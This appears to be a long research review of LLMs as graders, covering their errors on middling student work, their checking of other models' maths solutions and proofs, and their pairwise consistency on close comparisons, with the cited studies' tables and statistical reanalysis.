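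The models were most accurate on middling assignments because they gave nearly everything a middling mark. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Inconsistent human marking explains some of this narrowing, because an unusually high or low mark is partly luck and a second marker would tend to give a less extreme one. In the studies Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, the second would put the two assignments 4.7 to 9.3 points apart on average, still well above the models' difference.

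Whether graders make their largest errors on middling work depends partly on the marking scheme. A grader that gives a single overall mark can be roughly right about middling work by always giving marks near the average. That strategy doesn't help with a checklist, where the grader has to decide which ideas are present.

### Whether the errors are unfair to students

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues argue that errors on middling answers are a fairness problem. Students usually write such answers when their understanding is still developing, and earlier research suggests that these students are better able to use feedback than weaker students. Middling answers mix right and wrong ideas, so a student may be especially confused if the grader rejects a part that was right. The researchers propose a standard called quality-conditioned fairness, which requires a grader to be equally accurate at every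 level of answer quality.

The argument is stronger if human markers don't have the same weakness. The second biology expert was accurate throughout, but had experience with the rubric and had just reviewed it with the first expert. Tang and colleagues found less consistency among four physics instructors who used a looser rubric. The instructors' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for very good and very bad answers but only 0.28 for middling ones. With a detailed checklist and a new set of answers, it was 0.94 for very good and very bad answers and 0.89 for middling ones.

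The figure of 0.28 exaggerates the problem because it comes from only three answers, which apparently had similar average marks, from 11.5 to 14.25 out of 18. The measure compares disagreement between markers with the differences between answers, so it is lower when answers get similar marks. The standard deviation of the four instructors' marks for the same answer averaged about 2.1 points for those three and 1.5 for the others. So human markers may also struggle with middling answers, but a clear checklist seems to help them more than it helped the LLMs in the biology study.

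It's also unclear how much the errors harm individual students. A student who writes one middling answer may write excellent answers to other questions, so the errors might not affect the same students each time. Because all 152 students answered both biology questions, the researchers could check whether the same students received the least accurate grading on both.

The harm also depends on what the grades are for. If a grader misses two ideas and wrongly credits two others, the student's total mark is unaffected, but four pieces of feedback are wrong. The student is told to add two ideas that were already there and isn't told about two that are missing. The study did not measure the balance between these two kinds of mistake or their effect on learning.

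Equal accuracy is not enough as a standard, because a grader could be equally bad at every level of answer quality. If GPT-5.2 got 2.5 categories wrong on every answer to the smoking question, it would satisfy quality-conditioned fairness, but students with very good or very bad answers would be worse off and those with middling answers would gain almost nothing.

Established testing standards in the United States require test developers to report measurement error at several score levels unless there is evidence that it is constant, according to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026). Reporting LLM graders' errors this way would also show which students they affect. In the study of psychology assignments, the models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high, so a student close to failing might not find out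 in time to get help.

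## Checking solutions written by other models

An LLM grader often has to decide whether another model's solution to a maths problem is right without a reference answer or marking scheme. This can be hard because the problem is difficult, or because the solution comes from a strong model whose mistakes are hard to spot.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects using GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions and graded those of all 15 models, including its own. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in maths, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning about written passages and science questions. All had known answers, which the graders were not shown. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.

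Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The difficulty score of a problem $x$ is the average pass rate:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{G} \hat{p}_G(x)$$

Here $\hat{p}_G(x)$ is the share of model $G$'s 64 attempts at problem $x$ that were correct, so a high score means an easy problem. The score measures how hard a problem is to solve rather than how hard its solutions are to grade. It avoids circularity because it uses none of the graders' verdicts.

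### Why accuracy has to be split in two

A grader's true positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. If a share $c$ of the solutions are correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c \times \text{true positive rate} + (1-c) \times \text{true negative rate}$$

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 40% of incorrect ones, however hard the problem. On easy problems, where 90% of solutions are correct, its accuracy is 85%. On hard problems, where only 10% are correct, its accuracy is 45%. Its degradation curve falls 40 points although its behaviour hasn't changed. Separate curves for the two rates would both be flat.

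Zhou and colleagues therefore plotted the two rates separately. For each problem, they also gave the graders four correct and four incorrect solutions from each author where possible. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates.

Measuring accuracy separately on correct and flawed proofs also exposes graders that nearly always give the same verdict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs it was given, a problem that a test with only flawed proofs would not have revealed.

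### Harder problems and rejected correct solutions

Zhou and colleagues found that graders accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, but their rejection of incorrect solutions showed no clear trend. This pattern appeared in all three subject areas. It also held when the researchers estimated difficulty without the official answers, by measuring how much eight solutions from one small model disagreed with each other.

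The researchers attribute this to graders often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small Qwen model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o wrongly calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

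To see how common this was, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's written reasoning. It found them in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, and in a smaller share on easier problems. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause of false rejections, but GPT-4.1-mini found no solving mistakes in most of them, even on hard problems.

A simple model shows why solving mistakes would affect the two rates so differently. Suppose a grader only compares answers on a multiple-choice question with $k$ options. It solves the question with probability $s$, and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. It accepts a correct solution only if it solved the question, but it can reject an incorrect solution even after choosing a wrong answer itself, as long as the two wrong answers differ:

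$$\text{true positive rate} = s, \qquad \text{true negative rate} = s + (1-s)\,\frac{k-2}{k-1}$$

With ten options, if $s$ falls from 90% to 30%, the true positive rate also falls by 60 points, but the true negative rate falls only from 99% to 92%.

If a question has three options and a grader never finds the right answer, the grader's true positive rate is 0% and its true negative rate is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for why graders did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

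Real graders reject far fewer incorrect solutions than this model predicts. They can be persuaded by an author's argument, and different models often make the same mistake.

The lack of a trend in true negative rates may also be specific to models that reason only briefly. Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that write long chains of reasoning before giving a verdict. These graders accepted more of the correct solutions and rejected more of the incorrect ones when the problems were easier.

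### Stronger authors and accepted mistakes

Graders were less likely to reject an incorrect solution when a stronger model wrote it. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The strength of the model that wrote the solution had less effect when the solution was correct. Graders accepted most correct solutions from any model, and slightly more from strong ones.

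The researchers measured true negative rates only on problems that every author model had got wrong at least once, using one incorrect solution per author model for each problem. This kept the strong authors' mistakes from looking subtle merely because they came from harder problems.

This difference greatly affects how well a grader works as a filter. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct and the grader accepts 95% of those. If the grader's true negative rate is 68%, about 75% of the solutions it accepts are correct, but if the rate is 17%, only about 53% are, which is barely above the 50% without a filter.

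Zhou and colleagues suggest that the errors weak models make are easier to spot. One problem was to find the probability that two numbers chosen at random from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. A grader can reject this solution for contradicting itself, without knowing that the answer is 13/18.

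GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic calculation or factual errors, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less common in solutions written by stronger models. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in true negative rates is due to the decline in these errors.

#### Other possible causes

Graders may also be more lenient with solutions that resemble their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' solutions were and found that graders accepted more incorrect solutions from models whose solutions were similar to theirs. Stronger graders were more likely than weaker ones to accept incorrect solutions from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept those from unrelated models.

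This could explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. It can't explain the whole pattern, since nearly all the graders in Zhou and colleagues' study caught fewer mistakes in solutions written by stronger models.

Wrong official answers could also contribute. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a strong author will often give the true answer and be marked incorrect, and a good grader that accepts it will be counted as missing a mistake. A weak author's answer to the same problem is more likely to be wrong. Even a few such errors could therefore make strong authors' mistakes look harder to catch.

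#### A later test of author strength

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading the author's explanation of an answer helps a grader judge it. Three graders, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The table shows how they handled incorrect answers to 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

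| Author | Author's accuracy | Mistakes missed at first, then caught | Mistakes caught at first, and again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 29% | 58% | 92% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 38% | 51% | 86% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 36% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 17% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 18% | 39% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 80% | 30% | 44% |

When a grader had noticed that DeepSeek-V3's answer was wrong, reading DeepSeek-V3's explanation changed the grader's mind 61% of the time. For OLMo2-7B, the rate was 8%.

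The comparison has two weaknesses. Each author's mistakes came from a different set of questions, so the strong authors' mistakes were probably on harder ones. The graders also reasoned briefly before the first verdict but not before the second, which may have made them easier to persuade.

The one clear exception was Llama4-Maverick on competition maths. It was right 90% of the time, but the graders caught 78% of the mistakes they had first missed in its solutions, compared with 62% for the much weaker Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 were right about 98% of the time on the same test, so their results there depend on very few mistakes.

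Zhu and colleagues also compared versions of one model, Tulu3.1-8B, from different training stages. Training on people's preferences between responses raised its accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 66% to 82%. Of the mistakes that graders missed at first, the share they caught after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60% over the same stage. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

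### When a better grader helps

People often choose a grader that is good at solving the problems itself. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually works, but that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is.

On hard maths problems, with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% however good the grader was at solving them. For example, on problems with pass rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. The researchers argue that even the best graders in the study weren't good enough at solving these problems to check solutions to them reliably.

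On medium problems, with pass rates of 40% to 50%, grading accuracy rose steadily with the grader's ability to solve the problems, with a correlation above 0.9. But the gain was modest. A grader that solved about 80% of these problems had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 70% for one that solved about half.

On easy problems, with pass rates of 80% to 90%, grading improved steadily with solving ability until a grader could solve about 90% of the problems. Beyond that, slightly better solvers were much better graders. On even easier problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Graders that can all solve a problem still differ in how well they notice subtle mistakes in another model's solution, which a test of solving doesn't measure.

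A better grader also helps less when a strong model wrote the solutions. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering strong models' solutions, because both graders missed most of the mistakes.

Filtering therefore helps weaker solvers more. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B's pass rate was 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's. When the researchers kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

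### Newer graders and mathematical proofs

The graders in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer models have focused on proofs, where a grader has to check the argument and can't just compare final answers.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours checking every step, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was. GPT-5 graded the solutions with a balanced accuracy of 90%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 59%. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct solutions but rejected only about 20% of incorrect ones. Weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct.

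*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had also marked. The next table compares results on all the proofs with results on a subset of 91 doctoral-level proofs. The true negative rates are strict, because a rejection counted only if the grader's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

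| Grader | True positive rate, all | True positive rate, doctoral | True negative rate, all | True negative rate, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82% | 82% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 99% | 39% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 96% | 32% | 32% |

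The older pattern holds for only some of these graders. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted fewer correct proofs at doctoral level, but the other four accepted about as many or slightly more. No grader in the table had a lower true negative rate at doctoral level.

The evidence about doctoral proofs is thin. The published percentages imply that only about 23 of the 91 proofs were valid, so GPT-5.5's 53% has a standard error of about 10 points. Kong and colleagues also removed proofs that were easy to judge, which probably made the two levels more alike.

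Newer graders may also reject correct work for different reasons than older ones. GPT-4o's false rejections often involved mistakes in solving the problem. In the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A strict grader can reject a valid proof even if it follows the argument correctly. The two models' tasks differ too much to show that newer models no longer make solving mistakes.

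On 31 doctoral problems, models that wrote more valid proofs tended to reject more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Skill at proving was therefore only weakly related to a score combining the two rates (0.21), which resembles the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems.

#### Separating skill from strictness

Changing the prompt can make a grader much stricter. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three prompts for grading competition proofs. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking made the models reject many more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27 points.

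Averaged over the prompts, the smaller models' balanced accuracy was at most about 10 points below that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13 points more often. False rejection rates were almost the same. Sometimes a grader repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or filled in a missing argument without noticing that the proof lacked it.

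Naik and colleagues partly fixed this by combining 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 76% to 85%.

To compare graders fairly, researchers can hold one rate fixed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how many invalid proofs a method catches if it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. With a deliberately weak grader, gpt-oss-120b, the results were:

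| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify, a more elaborate checking method | 70% | 85% | 58% |

The zeros mean that a method could meet the limit only by accepting every proof. The First Proof set contains 35 valid proofs, so a method could reject only one of them and stay within the limit, and a single unusual proof could change its result considerably.

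Not all newer models are lenient. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Every model's programs were better at rejecting failures than at accepting successes, with true negative rates of 79% to 96% and true positive rates of 21% to 70%. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. A program may reject valid solutions if it checks for only one way of completing a task, whereas a model reading a proof can wrongly accept a plausible argument.

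The source of the mistakes also matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to six competition problems, which let them control the type and severity of each error. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. But planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a strong author makes naturally. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that a grader's false acceptance rate should be measured on mistakes made by the model it will check.

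## Close comparisons and disputed verdicts

Graders often have to choose the better of two responses instead of marking one. This is hard when the responses are almost equally good, even if each is easy to follow. Some researchers therefore separate easy cases from hard ones by how close the two responses are, while others use disagreement between graders. Researchers have applied both methods to stronger models than the 17 small ones Cong and colleagues tested.

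*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had already measured how a grader's agreement with people varies with the gap between the chatbots being compared. GPT-4 and human experts compared answers that six chatbots gave to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when one had a much higher win rate.

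The researchers also had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed graders the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%, mostly because Claude-v1 preferred whichever answer came first.

### Measuring consistency without gold labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a test suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions, each with six answers that form 15 pairs. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very unequal ability, ranging from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Meta's tiny Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they tend to be similar in quality. The grader sees each pair in both orders and can prefer either answer or call a tie.

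SAGE has two measures of inconsistency:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the grader's preference changes when the order is swapped.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose a question has three answers, X, Y and Z. Judging each of the three pairs in both orders gives six verdicts. One grader prefers X to Y and Y to Z in both orders, but picks whichever of X and Z comes first. Its instability is 1/3. Its violation score is 1, because changing one verdict would make all six fit the ranking X, Y, Z.

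Another grader prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, whichever order the responses are shown in. Its instability is 0, but no ranking fits all three preferences. To fit a ranking, the grader would have to reverse its preference on one pair. That would change two verdicts, one for each order, so its violation score is 2.

Neither measure needs a gold label, because both compare the grader's verdicts only with each other. If a grader prefers X in one order and Z in the other, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever answer is better. A circle must also contain an error if the answers have a true ranking. Feng and colleagues therefore describe the violation score as a lower bound on the number of errors.

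The second measure adds little to the first in practice. Every unstable pair needs at least one changed verdict, so the violation score can't be lower than 15 times the instability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this minimum is 1.08 on the easy set and 3.75 on the hard set, and the actual scores are 1.09 and 4.08, so most of the contradictions come from swapping the order rather than from circles.

### How 13 graders did on close pairs

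The table shows each grader's instability. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set | Hard ÷ easy | Odds of an unstable pair rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 3.1 | 4.4 |
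| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 41.5% | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 46.7% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 2.6 | 4.7 |

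Inconsistency roughly tripled. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but GPT-5-Chat's rate in the full results is 43.6%.

The graders differ clearly in overall consistency but much less in sensitivity to closeness. From the easy set to the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability has the largest relative rise but the smallest rise in percentage points, because it starts so low. The odds of instability rise by similar factors, 3.6 to 5.1, for 12 of the 13 graders. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception, but it was already the least consistent grader on the easy set. On maths questions its instability fell from 37% on the easy set to 29% on the hard set. One possible reason is that six answers by the same strong model may all be correct, and a grader can consistently call them equal.

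Graders are inconsistent partly because their standards change from one comparison to the next. When a grader wrote its own marking criteria once for each question and used them for every pair of responses, instability fell by 16%.

#### Are the close pairs harder for people?

Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare answers to 50 of the questions. The researchers averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard set, which is 42% longer.

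Reading may account for some of the extra time. The average hard comparison is 1,911 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which would take over seven minutes to read at the 260 tokens per minute the researchers assume when estimating the cost of human labelling. Gemini 2.5 Flash may write longer answers than the weakest models in the easy set.

People were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The second figure would place them among the better graders on the hard set, but different people judged the two orders of each pair, so both figures include disagreement between people. The models' figures measure only whether each model agrees with itself.

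### Why a consistent grader can be wrong

A grader can do well on SAGE and still be wrong, as with the consistency tests that Choi and colleagues used. A grader that ranked every set of answers in the reverse of the true order would get a perfect score of zero on both of SAGE's measures.

Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is still a good proxy for accuracy. Across the 13 graders, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with gold labels. However, the graders ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models are usually both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation doesn't show that the more consistent of two similar models is also more accurate.

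Two graders can also each be consistent and still disagree with each other, in which case consistency can't show which is right. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders agreed with their own repeated verdicts 86% of the time but with one another only 76%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest preference for one position in the study. Its kappa with the gold labels was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers. Swapping the answers, as SAGE does, would reveal the position preference that repeating the same prompt would miss.

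Some graders are more consistent on harder material. Norman and colleagues compared how often swapping the order of the two answers changed a verdict on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers from 2023. The median for 16 graders was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts about 40% less often on JudgeBench. A grader that can work out which answer is correct may find one answer clearly better where a weaker grader finds both equally plausible, so how close a comparison is would depend partly on the grader.

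### When inconsistency on close pairs matters

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that tests of consistency give too much weight to close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Rasch model but compares two answers instead of a grader and a response. If answers $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the probability that a grader prefers $i$ is

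$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

With a gap of 0.1, the stronger answer wins only 52% of the time, so two independent verdicts differ about half the time. With a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time and two verdicts differ only 9% of the time. Inconsistency on close pairs is therefore normal, even for a grader that follows the model exactly. Putting two nearly equal answers in the wrong order also barely changes a ranking.

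The researchers tested this with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and two small Gemma models. The models compared 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, and the researchers turned the verdicts into rankings. Across the 12 combinations of model and collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the ranking matched human ratings. For the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25.

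Gemma-3-4B kept its preference on 22% of the readability pairs when the two texts in each pair were swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. The two models' rankings still matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's few stable verdicts were enough to put most of the texts in roughly the right order.

Twelve results from six models are limited evidence, but the argument helps to interpret SAGE. The easy set is the more relevant test when a grader ranks systems of very different quality. The hard set matters when a grader has to pick the best of several answers from one model, as it often does during training. Feng and colleagues had this second use in mind.

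### Verdicts that graders dispute

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, separated easy cases from hard ones by disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Ten reasoning models then marked each answer correct or incorrect, with the known answer in front of them. Each model used three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long set of rules and examples, at two levels of reasoning effort. This made 60 grader designs, which divided the answers into three groups:

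- 429 unanimous items, on which all 60 designs gave the same verdict
- 124 near-agreed items, on which at least 90% of the designs agreed, but not all
- 47 ambiguous items, on which fewer than 90% agreed

The researchers used the majority verdict as the gold label for the first two groups and labeled the ambiguous items by hand. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but 71.5% of the items were unanimous, and every design was right on those by definition.

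Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 resemble the hypothetical graders A and B. Each row of the table combines the three prompts.

| Grader | Reasoning effort | Overall accuracy | Near-agreed | Ambiguous | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Default | 96.7% | 99.2% | 60.3% | 86.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Default | 96.5% | 94.4% | 70.2% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Low | 96.6% | 96.8% | 64.5% | 87.1% |
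| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Low | 96.1% | 94.9% | 63.8% | 62.9% |

At default effort, GLM and Haiku have almost the same overall accuracy, but GLM is better on the near-agreed items and Haiku on the ambiguous ones.

Leniency is the share of a grader's mistakes in which it accepts an incorrect answer. At default effort, GLM made 59 mistakes in 1,800 verdicts, and 51 of them (86%) were wrong acceptances. Haiku made 63 mistakes, of which 34 (54%) were wrong acceptances and 29 were wrong rejections. Graders with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in leniency.

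Across all ten models at default effort, leniency ranged from 39% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from a related model. Average leniency fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest.

### Whether the two curves really cross

#### The ambiguous items

With only 47 ambiguous items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Haiku's lead of 9.9 points amounts to fewer than five items.

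Both graders marked the same items, so a paired calculation is more appropriate. If exactly one of the two graders is right on a share $q$ of the $n$ items, and their accuracies differ by $d$, then

$$\text{standard error of the difference} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

The share of ambiguous items on which GLM and Haiku disagreed isn't published, but designs that differed only in their model disagreed on an average of 36.5% of them. That figure gives the difference between the two models a standard error of 8.7 points and a 95% interval from about −7 to +27 points. Averaging over three prompts may narrow the interval somewhat. But ten models make 45 pairs, so some of their curves would probably cross by chance.

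Haiku's 10-point lead on the ambiguous items is also doubtful because it disappeared at low reasoning effort, where GLM was ahead by 0.7 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort generally made no significant difference to accuracy, so a real lead of that size should have persisted. The difference in leniency did persist, at 87% to 63%.

That difference could explain Haiku's lead even if the lead isn't due to chance. Most of the ambiguous answers were incorrect, which favours a strict grader. With the short prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted 64 of these answers over two runs, so at least 32 of the 47 must have been incorrect.

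If exactly 32 were incorrect, the published error counts at default effort give these rates:

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 76% | 67% |

The 10-point gap between Haiku and GLM disappears when correct and incorrect answers count equally. If more than 32 of the answers were incorrect, GLM scores higher. The evidence therefore suggests that Haiku is stricter than GLM, but not that it is better at judging ambiguous answers.

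Some differences are too large to dismiss in this way. At default effort, gpt-oss-120b was right on 83% of the ambiguous items and Gemini 3.7 Flash on only 34%. However, their overall accuracies also differed, at 98.0% and 93.9%.

#### The near-agreed items

GLM's lead on the near-agreed items has a different weakness, because the graders set the gold labels. A mistake on one of these items means disagreeing with at least 54 of the 60 designs. Each model has only six designs, so a model that was right when all the others were wrong would always be marked wrong.

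A few wrong labels could account for GLM's lead over Haiku. At default effort, GLM made 3 mistakes on these items and Haiku made 21. If GLM agreed with the majority on an item under all three prompts, Haiku disagreed under all three, and the majority was wrong, correcting the label would remove three mistakes from Haiku's count and add three to GLM's. Three such items would leave both graders with 12 mistakes.

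Models do sometimes agree on a wrong verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched the people only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimated how many independent graders the panel was worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

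where $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. The 60 designs are probably worth far fewer than 60 independent graders too, since they come from only ten models.

The graders' majority verdict is likely to be more reliable on the exam answers than on Kohli's sentences, which people often disagree about. The graders also had the known answer, which should make them less likely to accept a wrong answer because they made the same mistake, a problem that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Even so, Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that taking labels from the graders' consensus weakens their findings about accuracy.

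## Whether people and models find the same responses hard

A researcher could treat a response as hard if human markers disagree about it or take a long time to mark it. Difficulty bands based on these signs would avoid circularity, but they would suit LLM graders only if people and models find the same responses hard.

### Features of the responses that models misgrade

Cong and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates for SciEntsBank and Beetle with 12 features of the students' responses. The table shows the correlations for eight of them. A positive number means that responses with more of the feature tended to be harder for the 17 graders.

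| Feature of the response | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the reference answer | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Word-pair overlap with the reference answer | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Contradiction of the reference answer | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Distance from other students' responses | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer | −0.20 | −0.16 |
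| Missing parts of the reference answer | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Length in words | −0.01 | 0.05 |

For entailment and contradiction, a language model read the reference answer and the response and returned separate probabilities that the response follows from the reference answer, contradicts it, or does neither.

Word overlap is the share of the reference answer's different words that also appear in the response. The reference answer "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt" has six different words, and the response "The water dried up and left the salt" contains three of them, so the overlap is 50%. The response "I put it on the evaporating dish" shares only "the" and scores 17%, although its gold label is "correct". The irrelevant response "Poured the top of the vial out" also scores 17%. Word-pair overlap is the same calculation for pairs of neighbouring words.

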